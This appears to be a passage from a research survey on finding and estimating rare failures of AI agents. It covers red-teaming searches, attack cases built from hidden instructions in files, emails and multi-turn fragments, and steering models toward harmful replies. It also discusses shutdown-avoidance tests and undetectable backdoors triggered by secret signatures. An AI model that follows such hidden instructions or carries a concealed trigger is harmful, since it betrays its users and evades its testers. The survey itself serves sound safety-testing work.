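| T-MAP | 300 | 57.8% |

With fewer than five prompts per cell, searching each cell alone provided little to learn from, and trajectories added only about six points. They added 25 points when the search could use information from other cells. Without the record of tool calls, the share of cells with completed harm fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, and the share that ended in tool errors almost doubled, from 11% to 20%. Much of the record's value therefore came from helping the search find tool calls that worked.

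T-MAP also found more varied failures. It averaged 21.8 different successful tool sequences per environment, compared with 12.8 for the version that adapted prompts without trajectories. When the agent had access to several services, 46% of the sequences T-MAP found crossed between services, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. This helps find failures that need more than one input channel.

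The comparison is not entirely equal because T-MAP uses additional model calls to analyze trajectories. The archive also favors whatever the judge scores highest, so it may preserve the judge's false alarms. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores on 96 sampled trajectories.

### How much does seeing the trajectory help?

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary et al., 2025) provides the cleanest comparison of attacks with and without feedback. It gave the same attacking model three attempts at each test case and measured how many initially refused cases the model could turn into failures. Against GPT-5-mini, independent attempts succeeded on 34.2% of these cases. Showing the attacker its earlier attempts and telling it that they had failed raised this to 37.8%, and adding the agent's trajectories raised it to 45.6%.

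The middle condition hides the target's responses, which is the control that Jain and colleagues' experiment lacked. The next table uses this condition for SIRAJ and the closest equivalent for the other two methods. The last column shows how many times higher the odds of success were with feedback from inside the run.

| Search and target | Budget for each version | Without feedback from the run | With it | Odds multiplied by |
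|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRAJ, GPT-5-mini | 3 attempts per case | 37.8% | 45.6% | 1.4 |
| SIRAJ, GPT-5 | 3 attempts per case | 47.3% | 52.2% | 1.2 |
| SIRAJ, o4-mini | 3 attempts per case | 49.6% | 55.8% | 1.3 |
| VeriGrey, GPT-4.1, all goals | 100 runs per user task | 59.6% | 70.7% | 1.6 |
| VeriGrey, GPT-4.1, hard goals | 100 runs per user task | 21.6% | 43.3% | 2.8 |
| T-MAP, GPT-5-mini | 300 prompts per environment | 32.5% | 57.8% | 2.8 |

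Feedback helped every time, but the methods count success differently, so the larger factors for VeriGrey and T-MAP do not prove that either uses feedback better than SIRAJ does. The comparison omits AgentVigil because its published percentages do not isolate the effect of feedback at an equal budget.

These figures also don't show how the number of runs needed to find a failure grows with the number of steps the failure requires. To measure that, researchers would have to count the runs for failures of different lengths, with and without feedback. VeriGrey's results for easy and hard goals come closest to this, but its hard goals also involve more sensitive actions.

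### Returning to a saved state

The searches described so far restart the agent for every test. *Go-Explore* (2019), a method for training agents to play difficult games, instead keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It selects one, returns to it without trying anything new on the way, and explores from there. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), the archive keeps the search from losing track of promising situations, and returning before exploring keeps random actions from diverting the agent on the way back.

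For the office assistant, trying 50 different emails at step 20 would take 1,000 steps if every run began at the start, but only 69 if each email were tried from a saved copy of the assistant's state after step 19. The saving is greater when the state is rare. If one run in 100 reaches it and one continuation in 100 then fails, finding a failure takes 10,000 runs on average when every run starts from the beginning. Saving the state reduces this to about 100 runs to reach it and 100 continuations to find the failure.

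The saved copy must include everything that can affect what happens next: the conversation, the agent's stored memory, its files and mailboxes, the state of any outside services, and pending events. The language model is usually easy to restore, because the tester can give it the same context again. The environment is harder to restore. A tester can copy a simulated mailbox but can't unsend a real email or reset another company's database.

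If the tester restores the conversation but not the environment, the two may contradict each other. For example, the conversation might return to a point before the assistant paid an invoice, while the invoice remains paid in the environment. The assistant might then pay it again, and the tester would record a failure caused by the faulty restoration.

The tester could instead replay the run from the beginning, but this becomes less reliable as runs get longer. If the agent repeats each earlier step with 90% probability, it reproduces a 20-step run 12% of the time and a 40-step run only 1.5% of the time. Forcing the recorded steps and supplying the recorded tool results would restore the context but not a working environment. *Go-Explore* suggests, as future research, training a policy that can return reliably to chosen states.

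### Go-Explore applied to an agent

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini with simulated files, email, web access and a command line. Their program restored a saved state, tried variations of the previous actions and archived any new states. They made 28 runs of 20 seconds to three minutes each.

The study does not show whether returning to saved states helped, because it includes no search that always restarts. Its figures for manual testing and random fuzzing are typical values from the literature rather than results from the same agent.

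The study does show how much chance can affect a short search. Bhatt and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether a state was new. One was based only on the names of the tools used, and the other also included the tools' arguments and outputs and recent messages. They ran each with five random seeds, which determine a program's random choices. The table gives the number of alarms, many of which were false.

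| Definition of a state | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full details | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The difference between the two definitions comes entirely from seed 42. Without it, both average exactly 1.75 alarms. Most of the other experiments used only seed 42.

Bhatt and colleagues' strongest negative finding is that giving the search extra rewards for apparent progress towards an attack is harmful. Those rewards reduced the number of alarms from 16 to one. But 16 was an exceptional result and one alarm is normal for the other seeds, which weakens the finding. In another experiment, they combined rewards, detailed states and specially chosen prompts, and found nothing. That run made no tool calls, so it may have broken down before any real search began.

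Simple settings sometimes worked. A 150-second run that compared states only by tool names found six attacks that met the researchers' stricter test, which required evidence that untrusted content had caused the dangerous action.

### When the signal is misleading

A search that rewards new tool calls may use its runs on behavior that is irrelevant to the failure. With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, and most may have nothing to do with the failure. Suppose a search has kept 200 inputs and varies one of them at random in each run. If only one of those inputs can lead to the failure, and one in 20 of its variations triggers it, the search needs 4,000 runs on average. Unguided testing that triggered the failure once in 2,000 runs would need half as many.

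Near misses can also look like ordinary behavior. The assistant calls the same email tool whether it sends the payroll file to the head of finance or to a stranger, so a search that records only tool names can't distinguish the two. Recording the arguments as well, as VeriGrey does, shows the difference. But if every change in an email's wording counts as new, the search keeps almost everything and can no longer use novelty as a guide.

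Refusals are difficult for the same reason. When Bhatt and colleagues' agent refused a request, it usually made no tool calls, and 96% of the different attack attempts landed in the same archive cell. The search could not rank refusals by how close they came to a failure.

A faulty detector is worse still, because the search will look for inputs that fool it. When Bhatt and colleagues used rewards without their other additions, the search raised 18 alarms and found no verified attacks. Specially chosen prompts produced only 13 alarms, but one was a verified attack. (These were single runs, so the comparison is only an illustration.)

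A tester can reserve half of the budget for unguided runs, so that even if the feedback is useless, the search takes at most about twice as many runs as unguided testing alone.

### Building test cases from parts

Decomposition can also help a tester write more varied tests. The ASEval framework builds each attack case from a usage scenario, a type of risk, an attack technique and a delivery method. Language models first write a harmless task with working files and several user messages, and another model call then adds the attack. If the attack is hidden in a file or web page, it appears only when the agent makes a matching tool call, so the tester doesn't have to guess at which step the agent will read it. Ma and colleagues produced 742 harmless tasks this way and built their attack cases from them.

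SIRAJ begins with a broad type of harm, such as leaking private information, and lists specific outcomes, such as leaking a password. For each outcome, a language model writes several cases, each meant to differ from the earlier ones in its expected tool calls or in the source of the risk. Sets of 30 cases written this way contained an average of 28.4 different tool sequences, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote 30 cases without listing outcomes or seeing its earlier cases.

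An existing, much smaller benchmark had only 5.8 different sequences per set. When Zhou and colleagues cut their own collection to the same size, it had 6.6, so most of SIRAJ's advantage over the benchmark came from generating more cases.

Both methods, like Jung and colleagues' X-AgentRed, assemble a complete case and run the whole agent on it, so they can find failures that do not exist in any single part. In one type of ASEval case, the agent adds harmless-looking fragments to a file over several turns, each of which would pass a test on its own, and then runs the finished program.

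In Ma and colleagues' ASEval results, 51.3% of attacks spread over several turns caused a failure in at least one of three runs, compared with 40.9% of attacks in a single user message and 13.6% of those in a single tool result. These groups contain different attacks, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. ASEval generates its cases in advance instead of adapting them to the agent's behavior, and the results do not show whether its components find failures faster than an equally large set of cases written without them.

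### When do tests of the parts apply to the whole?

A tester can save much more by testing the stages of a task separately and multiplying the results. This works if the outcome of each stage depends only on a recorded state, such as a completed form, and not on how the agent reached that state. The probability of failure is then

*P*(failure) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) *P*(failure | *s*),

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that the first stage ends in state *s*.

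Suppose the office assistant reads an invoice and enters the amount and account number in a form. A separate payment program receives only the form. If 2% of forms have a wrong account number and the program pays 10% of those, 0.2% of invoices lead to a payment to the wrong account. The tester can measure the two rates separately if the forms prepared for testing the payment program contain a realistic mix of errors.

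Now suppose the assistant also makes the payment, with the original email still in its context. The email that supplied the wrong account number may also claim that the finance department has approved the change. The assistant might pay 10% of the wrong accounts when it sees only the form, but all of them when it also sees the email. The true failure rate would then be 2%, ten times the estimate from separate tests.

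The tester could include the full context in the recorded state, which would make the formula correct again. But almost every run would end its first stage in a different state, and the tester would learn little about the other states by testing from one of them.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their guarantees about dangerous multi-step tasks hold only if, after every possible history, the agent is no more likely to complete the next stage than it was in tests from a prepared state. A limit on the average is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition is present in 1% of runs, and the agent completes both stages of a task when it is present and neither when it is absent. Separate tests would give a 1% success rate for each stage, which suggests that one run in 10,000 completes both, but the true rate is one in 100.

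When the condition does hold, testing stages separately can require far fewer tests. Suppose a dangerous task has four stages, any failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, and a tester wants to show with 97.5% confidence that a million attempts carry a risk of at most one in 10,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that about 1,200 tests of single stages would be enough if the agent failed them all, while testing complete runs would take roughly 37 billion failures in a row. If the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt, the number of single-stage tests needed rises to about 16 million.

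Real tasks often violate such assumptions. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) examined a method that estimates an agent's success rate from tests of separate milestones. The method's estimates varied less than those from running the whole task, but they underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks. For a dangerous task, an underestimate would make the agent look safer than it is.

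A tester can look for the problem by saving states from real runs and testing the next stage twice, once with the agent's full history and once with only the recorded state. A clear difference in failure rates would rule out multiplying the results. Similar rates would be some evidence that multiplying is valid, although the agent could still behave differently after a rare history. The developer can also help meet the condition by having the agent start each stage in a fresh context that contains only a structured record. That record should have no free-text fields, because they could carry over an instruction from an earlier email.

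## Can a rare failure's probability be estimated when tests almost never hit it?

A tester who finds one email that makes the office assistant leak the payroll file knows that the failure can happen, but not how often it will. The tester can use any search to find a failure, but must correct for how much the search raised the chance of that failure to estimate its probability. Several methods make this correction and have produced estimates as low as one in a billion for language models, but only for short texts.

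### What plain sampling costs

If a run fails with probability *p*, then *N* independent runs produce *Np* failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). The relative error of the estimate is the standard deviation divided by the average, which is close to 1/√(*Np*) when *p* is small. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100/*p* runs. A failure that occurs once in a million runs would require 10⁸ runs, which would take a single machine 190 years at one minute per run.

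A rough estimate of a failure's probability *p* takes fewer runs than a precise one. The 3/*p* runs that will probably reveal a failure are also usually enough to estimate *p* to within a factor of ten, but that still means three million runs when *p* is one in a million.

### Sampling from a distribution where failures are common

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. It then reweights them to recover the original probability. The estimate is

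(1/*N*) Σᵢ *I*(*yᵢ*) *p*(*yᵢ*)/*q*(*yᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is the *i*th trajectory, *I* is 1 if it fails and 0 if not, *p*(*y*) is its probability under the original agent, and *q*(*y*) is its probability under the proposal.

Suppose an assistant can fail in only one way, with probability 10⁻⁶, and the tester alters the model so that it fails half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 1,000 altered runs the tester sees about 500 failures, and the formula gives an estimate of 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about a billion runs to reach the same relative error.

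The method goes wrong when the proposal misses some of the ways to fail. Suppose the assistant can also leak the file by a second route with probability 10⁻⁶, but the altered model takes this route only once in 100 million runs. The true failure probability is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. A tester with 1,000 altered runs will almost always see only the first route and report 10⁻⁶, with nothing in the data to suggest a problem. In about one in 100,000 such tests, the second route will appear with a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to 10%. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though each individual estimate is wrong.

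### Steering a model towards harmful replies

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds the proposal from the model under test by adding a vector to its internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but moves the proposal further from the original model. To limit the difference, the method can blend the steered and original models' predictions for each token, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. An automated search chooses the settings using a tenth of the requests.

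They first showed that checking a single reply per request can miss many failures. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. When 10,000 replies were randomly sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

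With 10,000 replies to each request, even a very low false-alarm rate would inflate these shares. Sampling methods cannot correct this, because they estimate the probability of whatever the judge flags.

Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies. However, at that probability 10,000 plain samples contain only about one harmful reply, so they are a poor check on the rarest cases. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful replies. For one request, their method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which plain sampling could not realistically confirm.

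### Reaching one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal instead. They copy the model, then repeatedly sample outputs and adjust the copy's weights to make the target event more likely. They penalize the copy when its predictions move too far from the original's, and increase the penalty when a few samples begin to dominate the estimate. After training, they draw new outputs from the copy and reweight them to estimate the event's probability under the original model.

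The copy can be trained without any examples of the failure, but training needs a signal that rises as the failure gets closer. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. This would also encourage harmless attempts to delete data without permission, which waste samples but do not bias the estimate. A signal that ignored some routes to the failure would be worse, because the copy might almost never take them.

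They checked their estimates on events whose probabilities they could calculate another way. In most cases, the event was the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. A language model assigns a probability to every possible token at each position, so an output helps to estimate the chance of a rare token even if that token never appears in it.

The test used GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts. Estimating a probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time took about 1,100 outputs from the trained copy, compared with 92 million from plain sampling. Training the copy took another 38,400 outputs and most of the method's compute, but plain sampling still needed about 950 times as much compute as the whole procedure.

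Savings were much smaller for events that need several tokens, which are more like the joint failures discussed earlier. The table shows some results for three tokens in a 10-token text, with the same accuracy requirement.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples after training | Plain cost divided by total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| Fixed order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
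| Fixed order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| Any order | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |
| Any order | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 0.6 |
| Any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

Training a proposal is worth the effort only for the rare events. It also helps less when the tokens can appear in any order, because the proposal then has to cover six orders instead of one, and there may be far more routes than that to an agent's failure.

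Dorman and colleagues sample rare outputs without building a separate model. Their method cuts an existing output at a random point, has the original model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result with a probability that depends on a score. It repeats this process at several strengths of bias, then reweights the samples to combine them. They tested it on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read, unusually probable or unusually improbable. The method reached scores that none of 4.2 million ordinary samples reached, using about the same number of tokens.

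These were not safety failures, and some of the highest-scoring stories were nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times. The method also needs a score that changes gradually, which Dorman and colleagues say testers would have to construct for behavior that is almost always absent. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their single-token events, it worked at moderate probabilities but found no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵, even with 38% more compute than their own method used.

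### Dividing a rare event into likelier stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the agent unchanged. The tester defines stages on the way to the failure, runs the agent until some runs reach the first stage, and starts new runs from copies of those. Repeating this at each stage gives a series of moderate probabilities, whose product is the probability of the failure:

*P*(failure) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × *P*(failure | last stage).

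Suppose a failure with probability 10⁻⁶ has six stages, each with probability 0.1. With *n* runs at each stage, the squared relative error of one stage's estimate is 0.9/(0.1*n*), or 9/*n*. If the stages are independent, the squared errors add up to about 54/*n*. For a total error of 10%, 54/*n* must equal 0.01, so *n* must be 5,400. The six stages take 32,400 runs in total, each covering only part of the task, compared with 100 million full runs for plain sampling.

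With *L* such stages, the total is 900*L*² runs. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would therefore take 72,900 runs instead of 10¹¹. The number of runs grows with the square of the logarithm of 1/*p*, because a longer chain has more stages and each stage's estimate must also be more accurate.

The calculation assumes that all runs at a given stage have the same chance of reaching the next one. The tester needs a measure of progress that makes this roughly true, and must be able to restart runs from the middle, which requires saving and restoring the agent's whole environment. Every failure must also pass through every stage. If the first stage is "opens the payroll file", the method will miss an assistant that forwards an entire mailbox containing the file without opening it.

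Driving simulation is a good precedent for long runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) names autonomous driving among the fields where researchers have already studied rare failures. A simulator can save the position and speed of every vehicle and continue from that moment as often as necessary. The time left before a collision is a natural measure of how close a run is to failure, so the stages might be set at three seconds, two seconds and one second. There is no comparable measure of how close an office assistant is to leaking a file.

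### Splitting partial outputs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a splitting method that chemists use to simulate rare events such as protein folding. The method keeps a fixed number of partly written outputs, each with a weight. At regular intervals it groups similar outputs, copies those in small groups, and drops some in crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Because it never discards a whole group, a failure that skips the expected stages still counts toward the estimate. The estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the outputs, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

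In the main test, a 33-million-parameter model continued a children's story and a classifier decided whether the result was toxic. The estimated probability of a toxic result, based on about a million plain samples, was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 13 toxic stories. Every method in the table was limited to 14,336 samples, and the researchers repeated each estimate 40 times. The spread for plain sampling comes from the formula for its standard error. The last column uses the same formula for importance sampling, and this formula reproduces the published gains for the other methods.

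| Method | Average estimate | Spread between estimates | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Splitting, random groups | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Splitting, groups by toxicity score | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Splitting, groups by the model's internal state, then by score | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Steered importance sampling | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |

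The best version only halved the number of samples required, and the spread of its estimates was larger than the probability itself. Grouping by toxicity score was worse than not splitting, probably because it is hard to predict from a story's first words whether it will turn toxic. The model's internal state was a better early predictor. Steered importance sampling, Angell and colleagues' method, also did worse than plain sampling on this task, so whether it reduces the number of samples needed evidently depends on the target.

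Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to larger models, but the events were not very rare. In three categories reported for Llama-3.1-8B, their probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. Plain sampling can estimate such probabilities to within 10% of their true values using a few thousand to about 40,000 samples.

Splitting lets testers reuse their samples if they change the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the failure probability rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the reused splitting samples were off by 1% to 14%, while those from two importance-sampling methods were off by about 60%, because their proposal distributions had concentrated on failures under the old definition.

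### Learning the measure of progress

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the measure of progress from examples. It uses the internal state of a model that judges replies to score how close each reply is to known failures. It then sets its stages so that about a tenth of the samples pass each one.

They tested it on recorded attacks in which one language model tried to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B over 20 turns, using 2,016 harmful and harmless goals. Averaged over five turns, the estimates were within 2.6% of reference values. The agreement is good, but it doesn't prove the estimates are that accurate, because the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%.

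The events were also rare only because Wang and colleagues assumed that few users were attackers. They multiplied the attacks' success rates, which ranged from 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers, such as one in 1,000 users. A tester could measure a 5% success rate to within 10% using about 2,000 plain runs, then do the same multiplication.

The method's error was about 42% on a different style of attack. It fell to 2.9% after recalibration with labeled examples of the new attack, which a tester facing an unfamiliar attack would not have.

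Under the assumptions of the mathematical guarantee, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate might fall below the true probability, and underestimation is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

The next table compares the sampling methods. Their savings are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different events and standards of accuracy.

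| Source | Target event | Lowest probability with a reference value | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful reply to one request | About 10⁻⁴ | 10–20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Particular tokens in a short text | About 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times, including training, for single tokens between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic continuation of a story | About 10⁻⁵ | About 2 times at best in the main test |
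| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak, scaled by share of attackers | 5% before scaling | Not measured for jailbreaks |

### Forecasting queries that nobody has tested

These methods estimate the risk of one prompt. A company also needs to know about the worst of the many prompts it will receive after release. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a small sample of queries. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. The forecast then has three steps:

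1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/*n*, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. According to this theory, the far tails of many distributions have one of a few shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that makes this plot straight.

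Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent's magnitude has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again, giving 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast is therefore 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. The earlier forecasts of ASR@N instead predict the results of more attempts on the same targets.

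In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

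Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, and its estimates were off by an average factor of only 1.5.

Many low-risk queries can also add up to a high risk. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, and with 1,000 test queries their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

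All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 is of a new kind that produces harm half the time. In the example above, a tester whose sample contained none of these would forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 deployment queries has a 1.7% chance of producing harm, when about ten of them would have a 50% chance.

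Small changes in wording can have effects this large. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. One request to Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of eliciting a harmful reply, but the estimate for its riskiest paraphrase was 28%, about two million times higher. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but harmful replies did appear sooner when the researchers sampled normally from the paraphrases that looked riskiest.

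They also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, with good results. However, they split the paraphrases at random between the test set and the simulated deployment, so nearly every "unseen" query reworded a request in the test set. Forecasting the risk from such queries is much easier than forecasting the risk from new users' requests.

### From one reply to an agent's run

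Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is probably the closest to an agent's choices. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding a shutdown, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of five percentage points. But the model only had to pick an answer, not carry out the action, and a model may behave differently when it has tools.

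Tools complicate importance sampling less than they may seem to. The probability of an agent's trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's outputs and of everything the environment sends back. If the proposal changes only the agent, the environment's probabilities are the same in *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) and cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know how likely a particular web page or email was. Angell and colleagues give a formula of this kind for conversations with a simulated user, but they did not test it.

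The length of the run is a much bigger problem, because the weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor for every token the agent writes. Suppose that, among failing runs, each altered token adds an independent random amount to the logarithm of the weight, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over *L* tokens the variance is 0.01*L*. If the weights then follow the usual log-normal distribution, a sample of failures is worth only a fraction *e*^(−0.01*L*) of its size:

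| Tokens written by the altered model | Value of 1,000,000 failing runs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 610,000 |
| 500 | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 45 |
| 2,000 | less than 1 |

The longest texts in Yang and colleagues' experiments had 50 tokens, while an agent can easily write 2,000 in one task. Their method remained fairly effective over that short range, with savings of about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens and 950-fold at 50.

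A tester can limit the problem by altering the model only at a few critical decisions, since unaltered tokens contribute a factor of exactly 1. With 50 altered tokens, the loss in this example would be the same for a run of any length. But the tester would have to know which decisions matter, and would underestimate the risk if the agent could also fail through other decisions.

Splitting has no such weights to control, so it may suit long runs better. Unlike steering and training, it also doesn't require access to the model's internals. But a poor measure of progress can make it less efficient than plain sampling, as the story experiment showed. Højmark et al. examined milestone tests for agents, which are closely related to splitting, and found that they underestimated the success rate on many real tasks.

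Over many turns, the estimate also depends on how the user behaves. A tester can simulate ordinary users with a language model, but the estimate then applies to those simulated users. If real users are more persistent or more confusing, the true probability may be quite different, and making the estimate more precise will not reveal this.

The same mathematics applies to an adversary that reads every reply before writing its next message, as long as the adversary is a fixed program, because its choices are then part of the environment. The SCARCE experiments used this type of attacker, although the method estimated the risk at each turn separately, using recorded attacks. The result holds only for that attacker. If attackers learn from one run to the next, there is no constant probability to estimate, only a chance of success within a given budget.

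Before using any of these methods on an agent, a developer could try the method on a failure that happens about once in 1,000 runs. About 100,000 plain runs would measure that probability to within 10% and expose a badly wrong estimate. The method could still give a wrong estimate for a failure that happens once in a million runs, if the agent reaches it by a route that the proposal or the stages leave out.

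## When does a failure become undiscoverable in practice?

A failure is undiscoverable in practice if the best available method has little chance of finding it within the test budget. Any cutoff for "little chance" is arbitrary, but 10% is convenient. The method matters as much as the budget. In the earlier example of a ten-stage failure, a tester without feedback needed trillions of runs, while one who could save the agent's state after each stage needed 200 partial runs.

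For a test run to show a failure, the run must contain the trigger, the agent must fail when it meets the trigger during a test, and the judge must recognize the failure. If these have probabilities *g*, *f* and *j*, each given the ones before, then *N* independent runs show the failure at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *gfj*)ᴺ.

More runs help only if all three probabilities are above zero. Five causes can make a failure undiscoverable, and they affect these probabilities in different ways.

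### Rarity

The table shows what a tester can expect from a failure that occurs once in ten million runs, if the judge always recognizes it.

| Runs | Chance of seeing it at least once | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 54,000 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 30 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 100 |

If an agent fails once in every 10 million runs, a million tests would probably not reveal the failure, but a billion runs by customers would produce about 100 failures. That may be acceptable if the agent sends a duplicate calendar invitation, but not if it leaks a payroll file.

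The first row matches a real test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation of this size is useful for comparing fairly common failures, but it has almost no chance of showing a failure this rare.

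With more computation, testers can find rarer failures. Running thirty times as many tests would raise the chance of seeing this failure from about 10% to 95%. Splitting and forecasting might reduce the computation needed, if they work as well on long agent runs as they have on some short texts.

A developer can also search deployed runs for failures, but only after the failures have happened. OpenAI monitors all external uses of Astra that involve tools. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, a billion runs will produce 100,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for every real failure in the example.

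### Triggers without partial signals

Many rare failures leave clues. For example, an agent might open the payroll file but not send it. The hardest failures to find give testers no sign that they are getting close. Cryptographers have proved that someone can build such failures on purpose.

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker hides in a model to control its behavior whenever the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly design the classifier so that tiny changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantee approval.

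The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and changes its answer if it is. A tester who can only submit inputs and read answers can't find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ without forging a signature. An almost valid signature has no more effect than random data, so the answers don't show the tester whether an attempt was close. Under a common security standard, forging a signature would take 2¹²⁸ operations, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which is roughly twice the number of input histories in the office assistant example.

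Someone who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the model's full parameters and training data, but it works only for certain simple models. In this construction, the malicious trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

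Later work covers more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, if the trainer scrambles the finished program with a powerful form of obfuscation. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues hide a backdoor in standard image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to the parameters and covering it with random noise. In their experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

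| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can examine | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and answers | Nobody can forge the signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, tampered randomness | Random-feature models and networks with one hidden layer | Parameters and training data | Certain lattice and graph problems are hard |
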